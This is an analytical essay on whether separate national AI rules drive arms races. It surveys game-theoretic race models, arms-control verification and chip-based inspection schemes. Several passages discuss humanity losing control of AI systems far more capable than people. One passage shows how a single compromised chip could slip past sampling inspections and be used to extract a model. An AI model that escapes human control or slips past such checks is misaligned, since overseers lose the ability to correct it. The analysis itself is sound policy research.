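# Do Separate National Approaches to AI Governance Lead to Arms Races? Theory, Historical Analogies and Evidence

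## The claim, and the steps it depends on

AI governance means the laws, standards and agreements through which governments and companies try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is national or regional. The European Union has its AI Act, China has its own rules on matters such as labelling AI-generated content, and the US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) described the overall system as a patchwork. A Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights and democracy binds the states that join it, but Csernatoni found its enforcement mechanisms weak. Chatham House, a London policy institute, judges that no international institution has yet made substantial progress on governing AI globally.

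Some writers think this state of affairs is dangerous. Verity Harding, who ran global public policy at Google DeepMind and now directs the AI & Geopolitics Project at Cambridge, makes the best-known current case against countries turning inward. In Joel Khalili's interview for WIRED, *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster* (2026), she predicts that the present course will lead to excessive government control over AI, less safe systems because countries could not work together on them, and "vassal states" that have to pick one superpower. Her essay in Harding, Turobov and colleagues' *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) argues that "isolationism and nationalism will not make AI safer, or any nation stronger" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*).

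Harding considers national capability really important for Europe and the UK and regards competition as normal, but she objects that isolation now crowds out every other idea in AI policy. In April 2026, Frederick Kempe, president of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote that the Industrial Revolution brought decades of upheaval and two world wars before the victors built a stable order. He warned that today's strained and fragmented institutions risk a repeat.

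Together, these arguments amount to a bigger claim than either writer makes alone. When the leading powers share no binding rules, each has a reason to rush AI development. Rushing makes AI less safe and adds to military build-ups, while self-reliance removes a reason to keep the peace. War or an AI disaster therefore becomes more likely than it would be under common rules. The claim depends most on this final comparison, which is also the hardest part to test.

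### The terms

People use "race" for several different things in this debate, and some of their disagreements come down to that.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmented governance | Countries set their own AI rules and policies with no binding common rules among the leading powers | The EU enforces its AI Act while no treaty holds the US and China to the same limits |
| Arms race | Two or more rivals build up military capability quickly, each largely in response to the other | Before 1914 Britain and Germany each built battleships in answer to the other's programme |
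| Technology race | Competition to develop a technology first, for commercial ends, military ends or both | The United States and the Soviet Union competed to land a person on the Moon |
| Security dilemma | What one state does to protect itself makes others less secure, so they respond in kind | One government builds AI to find holes in its own software, and a rival, fearing an attack tool, builds one too |
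| Instability (build-up) | A build-up that feeds itself | Two states raise their military AI budgets every year because the other did |
| Instability (crisis) | A strong incentive to strike or escalate first in a crisis | A government that fears losing its missiles to a surprise attack fires them early |
| Coordination | Any arrangement by which rivals adjust their conduct to one another, from talks to binding limits | Two governments agree to warn each other before missile tests |

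The contest over AI is clearly a technology race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes American companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in the hope of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at most mental work. Whether it is also an arms race is less clear. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the military analyst Paul Scharre put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget and preferred the term "adoption competition". Budget share is a poor measure, though, because software costs little compared with ships and can change how a military uses everything else. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) leaves open whether the military side is a real arms race or ordinary modernisation. Either way, evidence that companies rush to release chatbots does not show that states are racing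 to build weapons.

### Four steps

The claim breaks into four steps:

1. Separate rules make rivals race.
2. Racing lowers safety or raises military build-up.
3. Economic isolation splits markets and removes a reason for peace.
4. Together, these make war or disaster more likely.

Step one assumes that when a government makes its developers test for longer, they lose time and a rival without the same rule benefits. US Senator Ted Cruz drew the policy conclusion in 2025, in a statement quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), when he said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style regulation. But the step holds only if the race is partly caused by the lack of a common rule, so that the same rivals would race less under one binding limit.

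Separate rules need not clash, either. Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, reports on 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including NATO and the African Union. Based on the prevailing story, the Cambridge team expected the bodies to split along geopolitical lines, but found that they converged on aims such as accountability and data protection while differing on method. These aims are mostly not legally binding, and the sample excludes the national programmes of the United States and China. The findings are stronger evidence against the picture of regulatory chaos than against step one.

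Step two combines two results that need separate evidence. On safety, Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that under ordinary competition developers would take time to test their systems, if only to avoid liability, and that a race either pressures them to skip this or gives them an excuse to. On military use, they expect commanders to give more decisions to machines because machines are faster, and point to drones in Ukraine that already find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. They also quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people intend. This is a very direct official statement of step two, but it is a statement of priorities and does not show that any particular system became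 less safe.

The economic step draws on the old idea that countries that trade heavily have more to lose by fighting. Harding sees these ties becoming chokepoints, with one side withholding chips and the other withholding minerals. But the economist Diane Coyle, in *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), finds that the world economy "has barely deglobalised at all" and notes that components make up about two-thirds of world trade in manufactured items. Coyle also describes Washington using its control of key infrastructure to punish governments that do not comply, so close ties do not always reduce tension.

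Taiwan shows why this step is hard to settle. The island makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and US export controls limit what China can buy. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks Beijing might respond by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and, with it, TSMC, which makes the chips. Readers could take this as a warning against cutting China off, or conclude that the danger lies in everyone depending on a single island.

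Step four can end in war or in a disaster caused by the technology itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list three dangers of racing: a rival overtakes you, the race triggers a war, or humanity loses control of systems much cleverer than itself. Their argument about war mostly concerns crises. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes, so both sides may enter a confrontation expecting to win. A government that fears AI could locate its hidden submarines may also be quick to use its weapons, even if the fear is wrong. They cite an opposing view from the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat attacks on such submarines. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* predicts that arms-race dynamics will intensify, but describes the resulting increase in the chance of great-power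 conflict as "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest".

The steps form two separate arguments, one about economics and one about safety and weapons. The economic argument can fail while the other survives, because a country could close its markets and still sign an AI treaty, or keep trading and refuse one. Each argument has several uncertain steps, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If separate rules had a 70 per cent chance of causing racing, racing had a 70 per cent chance of lowering safety, and lower safety had a 70 per cent chance of making disaster more likely, the chance of all three would be about one in three.

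### Three rival explanations

Separate rules and racing might well appear together without the first causing the second.

Hostility between states could produce both fragmented governance and an arms race. Chatham House (2026) argues that geopolitical rivals cannot trust mutual constraints on military capabilities, and that governments chasing growth will not accept the friction of regulation, so better summits will not fix the problem. It also names Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, an event unrelated to AI rules, as a major reason for the revived interest in military and dual-use technology. On this account, fragmented governance is a symptom of rivalry. States would agree on common rules only after the rivalry had eased, and observers would then wrongly credit the rules with easing it.

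Causation may instead run the other way, with the race fragmenting the rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that race talk holds down regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". An episode that Niall Ferguson recounts fits this argument well. The White House planned to issue an order on May 21, 2026 setting up voluntary federal review of advanced models, then postponed it. President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that. In the version he signed on June 2, he asked some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release. Here belief in a race weakened a rule that was already voluntary. Weak rules may then speed up the race, and once each reinforces the other, it takes careful dating to tell which came first.

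The last explanation is that the race is between companies rather than states. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), says that the actual race to AGI is mainly between companies with headquarters in the United States. Coyle likewise thinks that people mistake a fight for market share among a few firms for a race between nations. If so, competition inside one country drives the pace whatever governments agree with one another, unless an agreement applies to the firms. But corporate and national competition are not entirely separate. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the same companies asking Washington for contracts, faster data-centre construction and lighter rules in the name of beating China. Niall Ferguson counts two races, one among companies and one between superpowers.

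These accounts imply different outcomes if Washington and Beijing tried to agree on a binding limit. If the original claim is right, the agreement would slow racing. If hostility is the root cause, one side would cheat or the two would never sign. If the cause is a government's belief that it is in a race, that government would remove any real constraints from the text before signing. If companies set the pace, the effect would depend on whether the limit binds them.

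### Whether talk of a race creates one

In 2015, a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global AI arms race would be virtually inevitable if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. In 2018, Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official, said there might be such a race but "we're not yet in it." CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) quotes both. Singh (2026) points out in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that by January 2026 a Pentagon memorandum was using the phrase "the AI arms race" in a passage about system architecture, without justifying it.

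Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can create one. Leaders who believe in a race invest faster. Their rival takes this as a sign of aggressive intent and invests faster too, and each round of investment seems to confirm that the race was real all along. They say the metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma. Harding similarly tells smaller countries that "[b]y believing it to be true, you make it true."

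The argument assumes that China was not already racing, at least not towards AGI. Transformer's article gives some evidence for this. China's main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led push on that scale would need. Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. The evidence for the effect of the words themselves is thinner. It includes a complaint that the China specialist Samm Sacks heard from a Chinese participant in Shanghai in 2025. The participant said that the opening line of the US AI Action Plan, which declares a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The complaint describes the mechanism that Arbel and Tokson propose, but it comes from one person at one meeting.

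The opposing view is that the rivalry is real whatever anyone calls it. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, holds that AI is changing what military power consists of. Niall Ferguson points to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that found flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades in widely used software. China had no equivalent, and softer language would not give it one. He calls Beijing's insecurity rational. Critics of the race metaphor concede much of this. Turobov writes that dismissing the competition "would be naive", and Harding considers it inevitable, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026).

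Both camps therefore accept that there is a rivalry, but they disagree about how much rhetoric adds to it. If Chinese policy shifted after American speeches, and American actions could not explain the shift, that would be good evidence that rhetoric adds a lot. Such evidence will be hard to find, because the same governments made the speeches and imposed the chip controls in the same years.

### What each kind of evidence could show

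Formal models represent states or companies as players with set goals and derive what each would do. They can show that, under stated assumptions, separate rules lead to racing, or racing leads to corner-cutting. They can also show which assumption the result depends on, but not whether real governments resemble the players.

Experiments give the cleanest evidence of cause and effect because researchers randomly assign participants to different rules. They suit small-scale tests of steps one and two, but researchers cannot randomly assign nuclear powers to a treaty.

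Historical cases have an advantage for studying the economic step and war because their outcomes are known. Archives also show what leaders feared and the order in which they acted, which helps establish whether rivalry, race or broken rules came first. But there are few cases, and each has many causes.

Statistical studies pool far more episodes and can test whether war is more likely after an arms race or a loss of trade. A persistent difficulty is separating the effects of either from those of existing hostility. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that arms races within an existing rivalry are associated with a markedly higher probability of war, but the rivalry may be causing both.

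Only current observation concerns AI itself. It bears on steps one and two, and the timing of events can help decide between the rival explanations. For instance, if the talks that Washington and Beijing were considering in 2026 produce a limit, observers can check whether companies then slow down. But the measurements are poor. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns that there are so many statistics on the AI race, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that someone could support any story by choosing among them. Current observation provides little evidence on step four, because the war and the catastrophe that the claim predicts have not happened.

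## Models of why states and companies race

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker who had served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, published the best-known mathematical model of an arms race in 1939. In it, a state arms faster the more arms its rival has (reaction) and slower the more arms it already has to pay for (fatigue). Old disputes or ambitions add a constant push on top (grievance). For state A:

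*change in A's arms = reaction × B's arms − fatigue × A's arms + grievance*

State B follows the same equation with the names swapped.

Two identical states with a fatigue of 2, a grievance of 3 and a reaction of 1 each settle at 3 units of arms. At that level, the rival's arms and the grievance each add 3 to a state's rate of arming, and fatigue subtracts 6. If reaction is 1.8 instead, each state settles at 15. The settling point is the grievance divided by the gap between fatigue and reaction, so it rises steeply as the gap closes. If reaction is above 2, there is no settling point and both states keep arming without limit.

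Hostility and reaction therefore have different effects in Richardson's model. Doubling hostility doubles the level of arms at which the two states settle, so it can explain large arsenals, but an endless build-up also requires a strong reaction. The effect of weakening that reaction depends on the starting point. Cutting it by 0.2 halves the arms of the pair that settled at 15, but lowers the pair that settled at 3 only to 2.5.

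States in Richardson's model react by habit rather than by choice, and the equations contain no rules of any kind. Later writers used game theory, which works out each player's best choice given what the others might do, to explain why a government would decide to race.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The usual argument for racing treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, but both prefer neither racing to both racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate the argument with the payoffs below before arguing against it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

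| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can leave and catch a hare alone. Swapping the two highest payoffs in the first table is enough to produce it:

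| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now racing is A's best choice only if B races. Both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, since neither side would gain by switching alone. A's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. With these numbers, A should hold back if it puts that chance above two in three.

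The difference matters for AI governance because it affects what kind of agreement could work. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is not credible unless something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty or a good chance of getting caught. In a stag hunt, an agreement can hold without penalties as long as each side believes the other will keep it, so talks and shared standards might be enough. Cooperation is harder still when a government would rather have everyone race than have everyone hold back, perhaps because it is sure of winning, since it then has no reason to want a common rule.

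Official statements only partly show which game the United States thinks it is playing. Lawfare, a national-security publication, quotes Vice President JD Vance's worry that pausing for safety could leave Americans "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Holding back alone scores 0 in both tables, so his worry fits either game. A better test is whether a government would prefer winning alone to both sides holding back, and the US AI Action Plan's goal of dominance suggests that the United States would. Rendall and colleagues expect that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

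Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that anyone with these preferences has misjudged the payoffs. They identify four beliefs behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who owns AGI, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. They argue that even someone who accepts all four should see that racing raises several separate catastrophic risks, including loss of control and preventive war. They also question whether the winner could dominate everyone, and add that one country's racing makes its rival more likely to race. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, which makes their position look very much like the stag hunt, but they find that certainty implausible.

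*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) similarly calls mutual restraint on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, the rational choice for both countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, disagrees. In a 2024 passage quoted in the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he dismisses hopes of a safety treaty as fanciful. He argues that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months' delay could leave them behind permanently. He also thinks "breakout", a sudden dash past the agreed limits, would be too easy. His objection would apply even in a stag hunt, because it concerns whether either side could trust the other to hold back.

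### Trading safety for speed

The two tables offer only two choices and leave out how racing makes AI less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report that became a journal article in 2016, models this effect. Most later models of AI races build on the paper.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70 per cent chance that its AI works as intended and a 30 per cent chance of disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for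 the team as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. When nobody knows how capable anyone is, the equilibrium safety level is:

*safety = spread of capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)*

with an upper limit of 1. The spread is the gap between the least and most capable team that chance could produce. At a spread of 1, dropping all precautions gains a team as much as that whole gap. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

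| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

In the model, having fewer teams and less enmity between them reduces the risk, as one would expect. More surprisingly, knowing each other's capabilities increases it, because a leader that learns a rival is close behind gains a reason to cut precautions. This is a problem for proposals to make AI programmes more transparent, although the model covers only knowledge of capability. Knowing that a rival was taking care might have a quite different effect.

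The model offers mixed support for the claim that separate rules cause racing. Teams cut corners because each sets its own safety level, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that coordination could move them away from the equilibrium when it is dangerous. But two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and no knowledge of each other choose full safety without any common rule. The varying factor here is enmity, which fits the rival explanation that hostility between states is the underlying cause.

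*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. The paper finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of it towards speed and makes the resulting AI more likely to be catastrophic.

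They also find that below a critical number of firms, each firm expects to gain if it achieves AGI, but above that number achieving AGI has a negative expected value and the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains why in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, more resources can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of the money on precautions, but past the critical number they make it less safe.

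"Fragmentation" in this model means many competing firms, not many sets of rules. A country with one strict AI law and ten leading labs is fragmented, while a world of two countries with one lab each and no treaty is much less so. The model's result is therefore strong theoretical support for limiting the number of racers, but only indirect support for common rules between governments. Bueno de Mesquita does see one link between competition and common rules, arguing that firms may sincerely want industry-wide rules because shared limits ease the pressure to sacrifice safety.

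Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can also lead firms to hold back and let rivals find out what goes wrong. They expect a race to the bottom when moving first brings a large advantage, and think it more likely the more similar the firms' technologies are.

### A race among three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much slower or safer AI development would be under one limit for everybody, which the results above do not. Its model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for making models more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers.

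A faster lab profits sooner and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. A one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals raises its chance of winning from a third to 55 per cent. Speed also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three labs, but each lab's research accounts for only a third of that risk. So a lab keeps the whole benefit of its own speed and ignores most of the harm its speed does to the other two.

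Gan expresses this as a hurdle, which is how much one month of delay must reduce the accumulated danger before a lab will accept it:

*racing hurdle = N × r + k × (N − 1) × p*

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly cost of waiting for profits (0.25 per cent), k measures how much timing affects who wins (7.5 per cent a month) and p is the prize's share of industry value (one half). With three labs, the first part is 0.75 per cent and the second is 7.5 per cent, so a racing lab slows down only if a month's delay cuts the danger by at least about 8.3 per cent. Under a common rule, the required cut is only r, or 0.25 per cent, because no lab loses ground when all slow down together and the rule is based on the whole danger.

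Racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months. Under a common rule it lasts 69 months. The chance of catastrophe depends on this choice and on how much computing power goes to safety research:

| | 5% of computing power on safety | 25% of computing power on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 75% | 53.6% |
| Common rule on research | 5.8% | 4.1% |

When racing labs spend five times as much on safety, it helps less than one might hope, partly because they respond by racing harder, raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. Gan therefore expects the race to continue under the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

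Restraint by one lab also achieves little. If one of the three nearly stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect competitors to slow down if a single firm credibly commits to caution. Gan finds that rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. When the prize is small compared with what the labs would be worth anyway, a little restraint by one lab makes its rivals speed up.

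The dramatic numbers on the racing side are inputs to the model, not results. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model can therefore show how much labs would gain by slowing down together if they raced this hard, but it does not show that real labs do.

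The common rule cuts capability research to 0.06 per cent of computing power, which nearly halts it. When Gan caps the delay in arrival at 12 months, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 47 per cent.

If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a benefit of 21 percentage points rather than 69. Gan notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5 to 10 per cent, though he expects the figure for a full-speed takeoff to be higher. Below about 12 per cent, labs in the model race even without a prize, because impatience for profits and each lab's disregard for the danger to the others are enough to push research past half of computing power.

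The most important assumption in Gan's model is that delay gives safety research time to work. If labs learned nothing about safety from waiting a month, the delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and labs in the model would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan also assumes that researchers learn at the same monthly rate however capable the current models are. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report a common argument for racing that rejects this assumption. It holds that safety research depends on having more capable models to study and to help with the work, so slowing the development of those models also slows safety research. Someone who accepts this argument should expect much less from a common rule than Gan does.

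If the players were states, several of these inputs would change. Some changes would lower the risk of catastrophe and others would raise it. With two players and everything else the same, racers devote only 11 per cent of their computing power to research and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. But a government that fears military domination may care far more about timing than a company would. In the three-lab version, doubling the sensitivity to timing raises research to its maximum of 95 per cent of computing power and the chance of catastrophe to 81 per cent. A government should also count the deaths of its citizens, whereas Gan's labs count only their own losses.

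The largest change is in who could impose the rule. The US government could bind three American labs by law, but they would still be competing with Chinese labs. No authority can bind both the US and Chinese governments, so they would need an agreement and a way for each to check that the other was keeping it.

### Whether a shared catastrophe holds racers back

It seems natural to think that states would stop racing if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, argues that they would not. Two players are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost and, if the system is safe, takes the prize. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same ruin. Leaving aside any share of the prize for the loser, the payoffs are:

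*leader = chance of safety × prize − chance of failure × ruin − cost*

*follower = − chance of failure × ruin*

A player prefers leading when the first line is larger than the second. The ruin term is the same in both and cancels, so the choice depends only on whether the chance of safety times the prize exceeds the cost.

Suppose the chance of safety is one half, the cost is 1 and each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe. A player will rush to deploy if the prize is worth more than 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 102. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", where rational players deploy although they expect to lose by it. If each player would lose 1,000 instead, the region stretches from 2 to 1,002, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without discouraging the race.

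A player who believes its system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry, and this incentive grows with the size of the potential disaster. Sharing the prize would help, but in this example the winner would have to hand over about 49.5 per cent of it to bring deployment back to the point that is best for both players together.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more hopeful result. In its model, two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause to make development fully safe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth less depending on the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. When C is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good.

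For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following thresholds:

| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technical uncertainty | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, little technical uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more technical uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

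Both states race below the first threshold, while above the second each pauses regardless of what it expects the other to do. Between the two thresholds, the states face a stag hunt, where a moratorium is in each state's interest if it trusts the other to keep it. A smaller advantage for the winner, or more doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, makes a pause easier to sustain.

The thresholds differ when one state is ahead. If its lead gives it an 88 per cent chance of winning and C is 2, the leader prefers to pause and the laggard prefers to race, whatever the other does. A unilateral pause by the leader would then give the laggard its best opportunity.

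The size of the disaster matters in Roussel and colleagues' model because a state's own restraint can make the disaster less likely. Their model includes an outcome in which both states pause and the risk disappears. The size does not matter in Tan's model, which assumes that the race is already under way, so if one player waits, the other deploys with the same chance of failure.

In their winner-takes-all case with equal states and little uncertainty, racing while the rival pauses raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to about 12 per cent. If the rival is racing, pausing lowers the chance only from 15 per cent to about 12, which is why C has to be so large before a state will pause alone. Tan's cancellation is the limiting case, where restraint accomplishes nothing.

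Tan makes a similar comparison with nuclear deterrence. A state that holds back from a first nuclear strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more cautious the state becomes. He also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, an American research institute, in which joint restraint is stable when the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes this result to the players deciding before the race has begun.

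The practical disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Tan treats the United States and China as already racing, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in July 2025 that the race to AGI had not started. The reasoning of Roussel and colleagues applies if a common rule can still make it realistic that neither government deploys. Tan's reasoning applies if each government is convinced that the other will deploy within months. In that case, a voluntary pause would not change the incentive to deploy.

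Beliefs about C also matter. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take loss of control seriously, citing expert letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that followed it. This shows that concern spread, but is weak evidence of what governments would give up. They give up little by setting up an institute, and later American statements about dominance and speed suggest that the United States would be reluctant to give up much more.

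In both models, racing also becomes less attractive as the winner's advantage shrinks, but nobody has yet been able to measure that advantage. RAND researchers have modelled how economic feedback could turn a temporary lead in AGI into a lasting constraint on a rival country. They warn that governments could overreact to a lead that would soon fade, or underestimate the conditions under which an early lead becomes permanent.

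## Models of when restraint holds, and the alternatives to agreement

A common rule can slow a race only if rivals accept it and keep to it, which they have rarely done with weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this mainly to a problem with inspection. A state will not accept a limit unless it can check that its rival is complying, but inspections thorough enough to confirm compliance may also weaken the inspected state's security. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that the information inspectors collect can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

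Suppose inspectors need to see 60 per cent of a weapons programme to rule out cheating, but a rival that sees more than 40 per cent could plan a successful attack on it. No amount of inspection would satisfy both governments, even if both would rather spend less on arms. If better instruments let inspectors rule out cheating after seeing 30 per cent, an agreement becomes possible. Coe and Vaynman find that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

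On this account, two governments could both want a limit and still fail to agree on one, and a better method of inspection could help them agree even before relations improved. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), political uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can also make arms control between adversaries possible.

AI looks like a hard case for restraint. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, start from the problem that states want to curb military competition without giving up civilian uses of the same technology. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), they place AI in an arms-control "dead zone". Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into both military and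 economic secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems easy to tell apart from civilian ones, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. That could help with weapons, but it would do little about a civilian model that its developer cannot control.

In *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) address the inspection problem by proposing AI chips with a built-in security processor that produces verifiable reports of how the chip has behaved. In principle, a foreign government could use these reports to confirm that a training run stayed within a limit without seeing the rest of the work. If two blocs distrusted each other's designs, each could supply one of two security processors, and the device would lock whenever the processors' outputs differed.

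Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and testing about one finished device in 1,000. If a cheater slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. If only one device were compromised, the chance of catching it would be 0.1 per cent, and one may be enough to extract a powerful model.

### Whether one side follows when the other stops

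Inspection matters because a racer that stops needs its rival to notice and stop too. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms, which they say could also represent countries. Each firm advances a technology at the same speed as the other until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Advancing the frontier also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so it disappears once both have stopped.

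At first the profits outweigh the danger, and each firm continues whatever the other does. Past a certain point, each firm would gladly stop if its rival stopped too.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past that point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will have no reason to continue against a competitor that has frozen its technology. The firms need no treaty for this, but they still go at least as far as a monopolist would, and may go further than is best for them jointly.

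If the news arrives late instead, a firm that stops falls behind its rival while still facing the danger. When the news is slow enough, racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome, although stopping can also be stable. With faster news, every stable outcome ends in a stop, but both firms overshoot because each would prefer the other to stop first. The expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

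Doubt about whether a rival will stop does more to undermine restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be a "crazy" type that never stops, and find that the outcome depends on how much firms trust that their rival is not this type. When trust is low, both firms always race to disaster. When it is moderate, stopping at once and racing forever are both stable. When it is high, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival is too likely to keep racing, which limits the chance that two rational firms race forever.

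Faster news can make matters worse before it makes them better. In one of their examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational:

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What the firms can do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 periods | Both can stop on an agreed date, though racing forever is also stable |
| About 0.6 to 2.3 periods | Both race until disaster |
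| Less than about 0.6 periods | One can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow |

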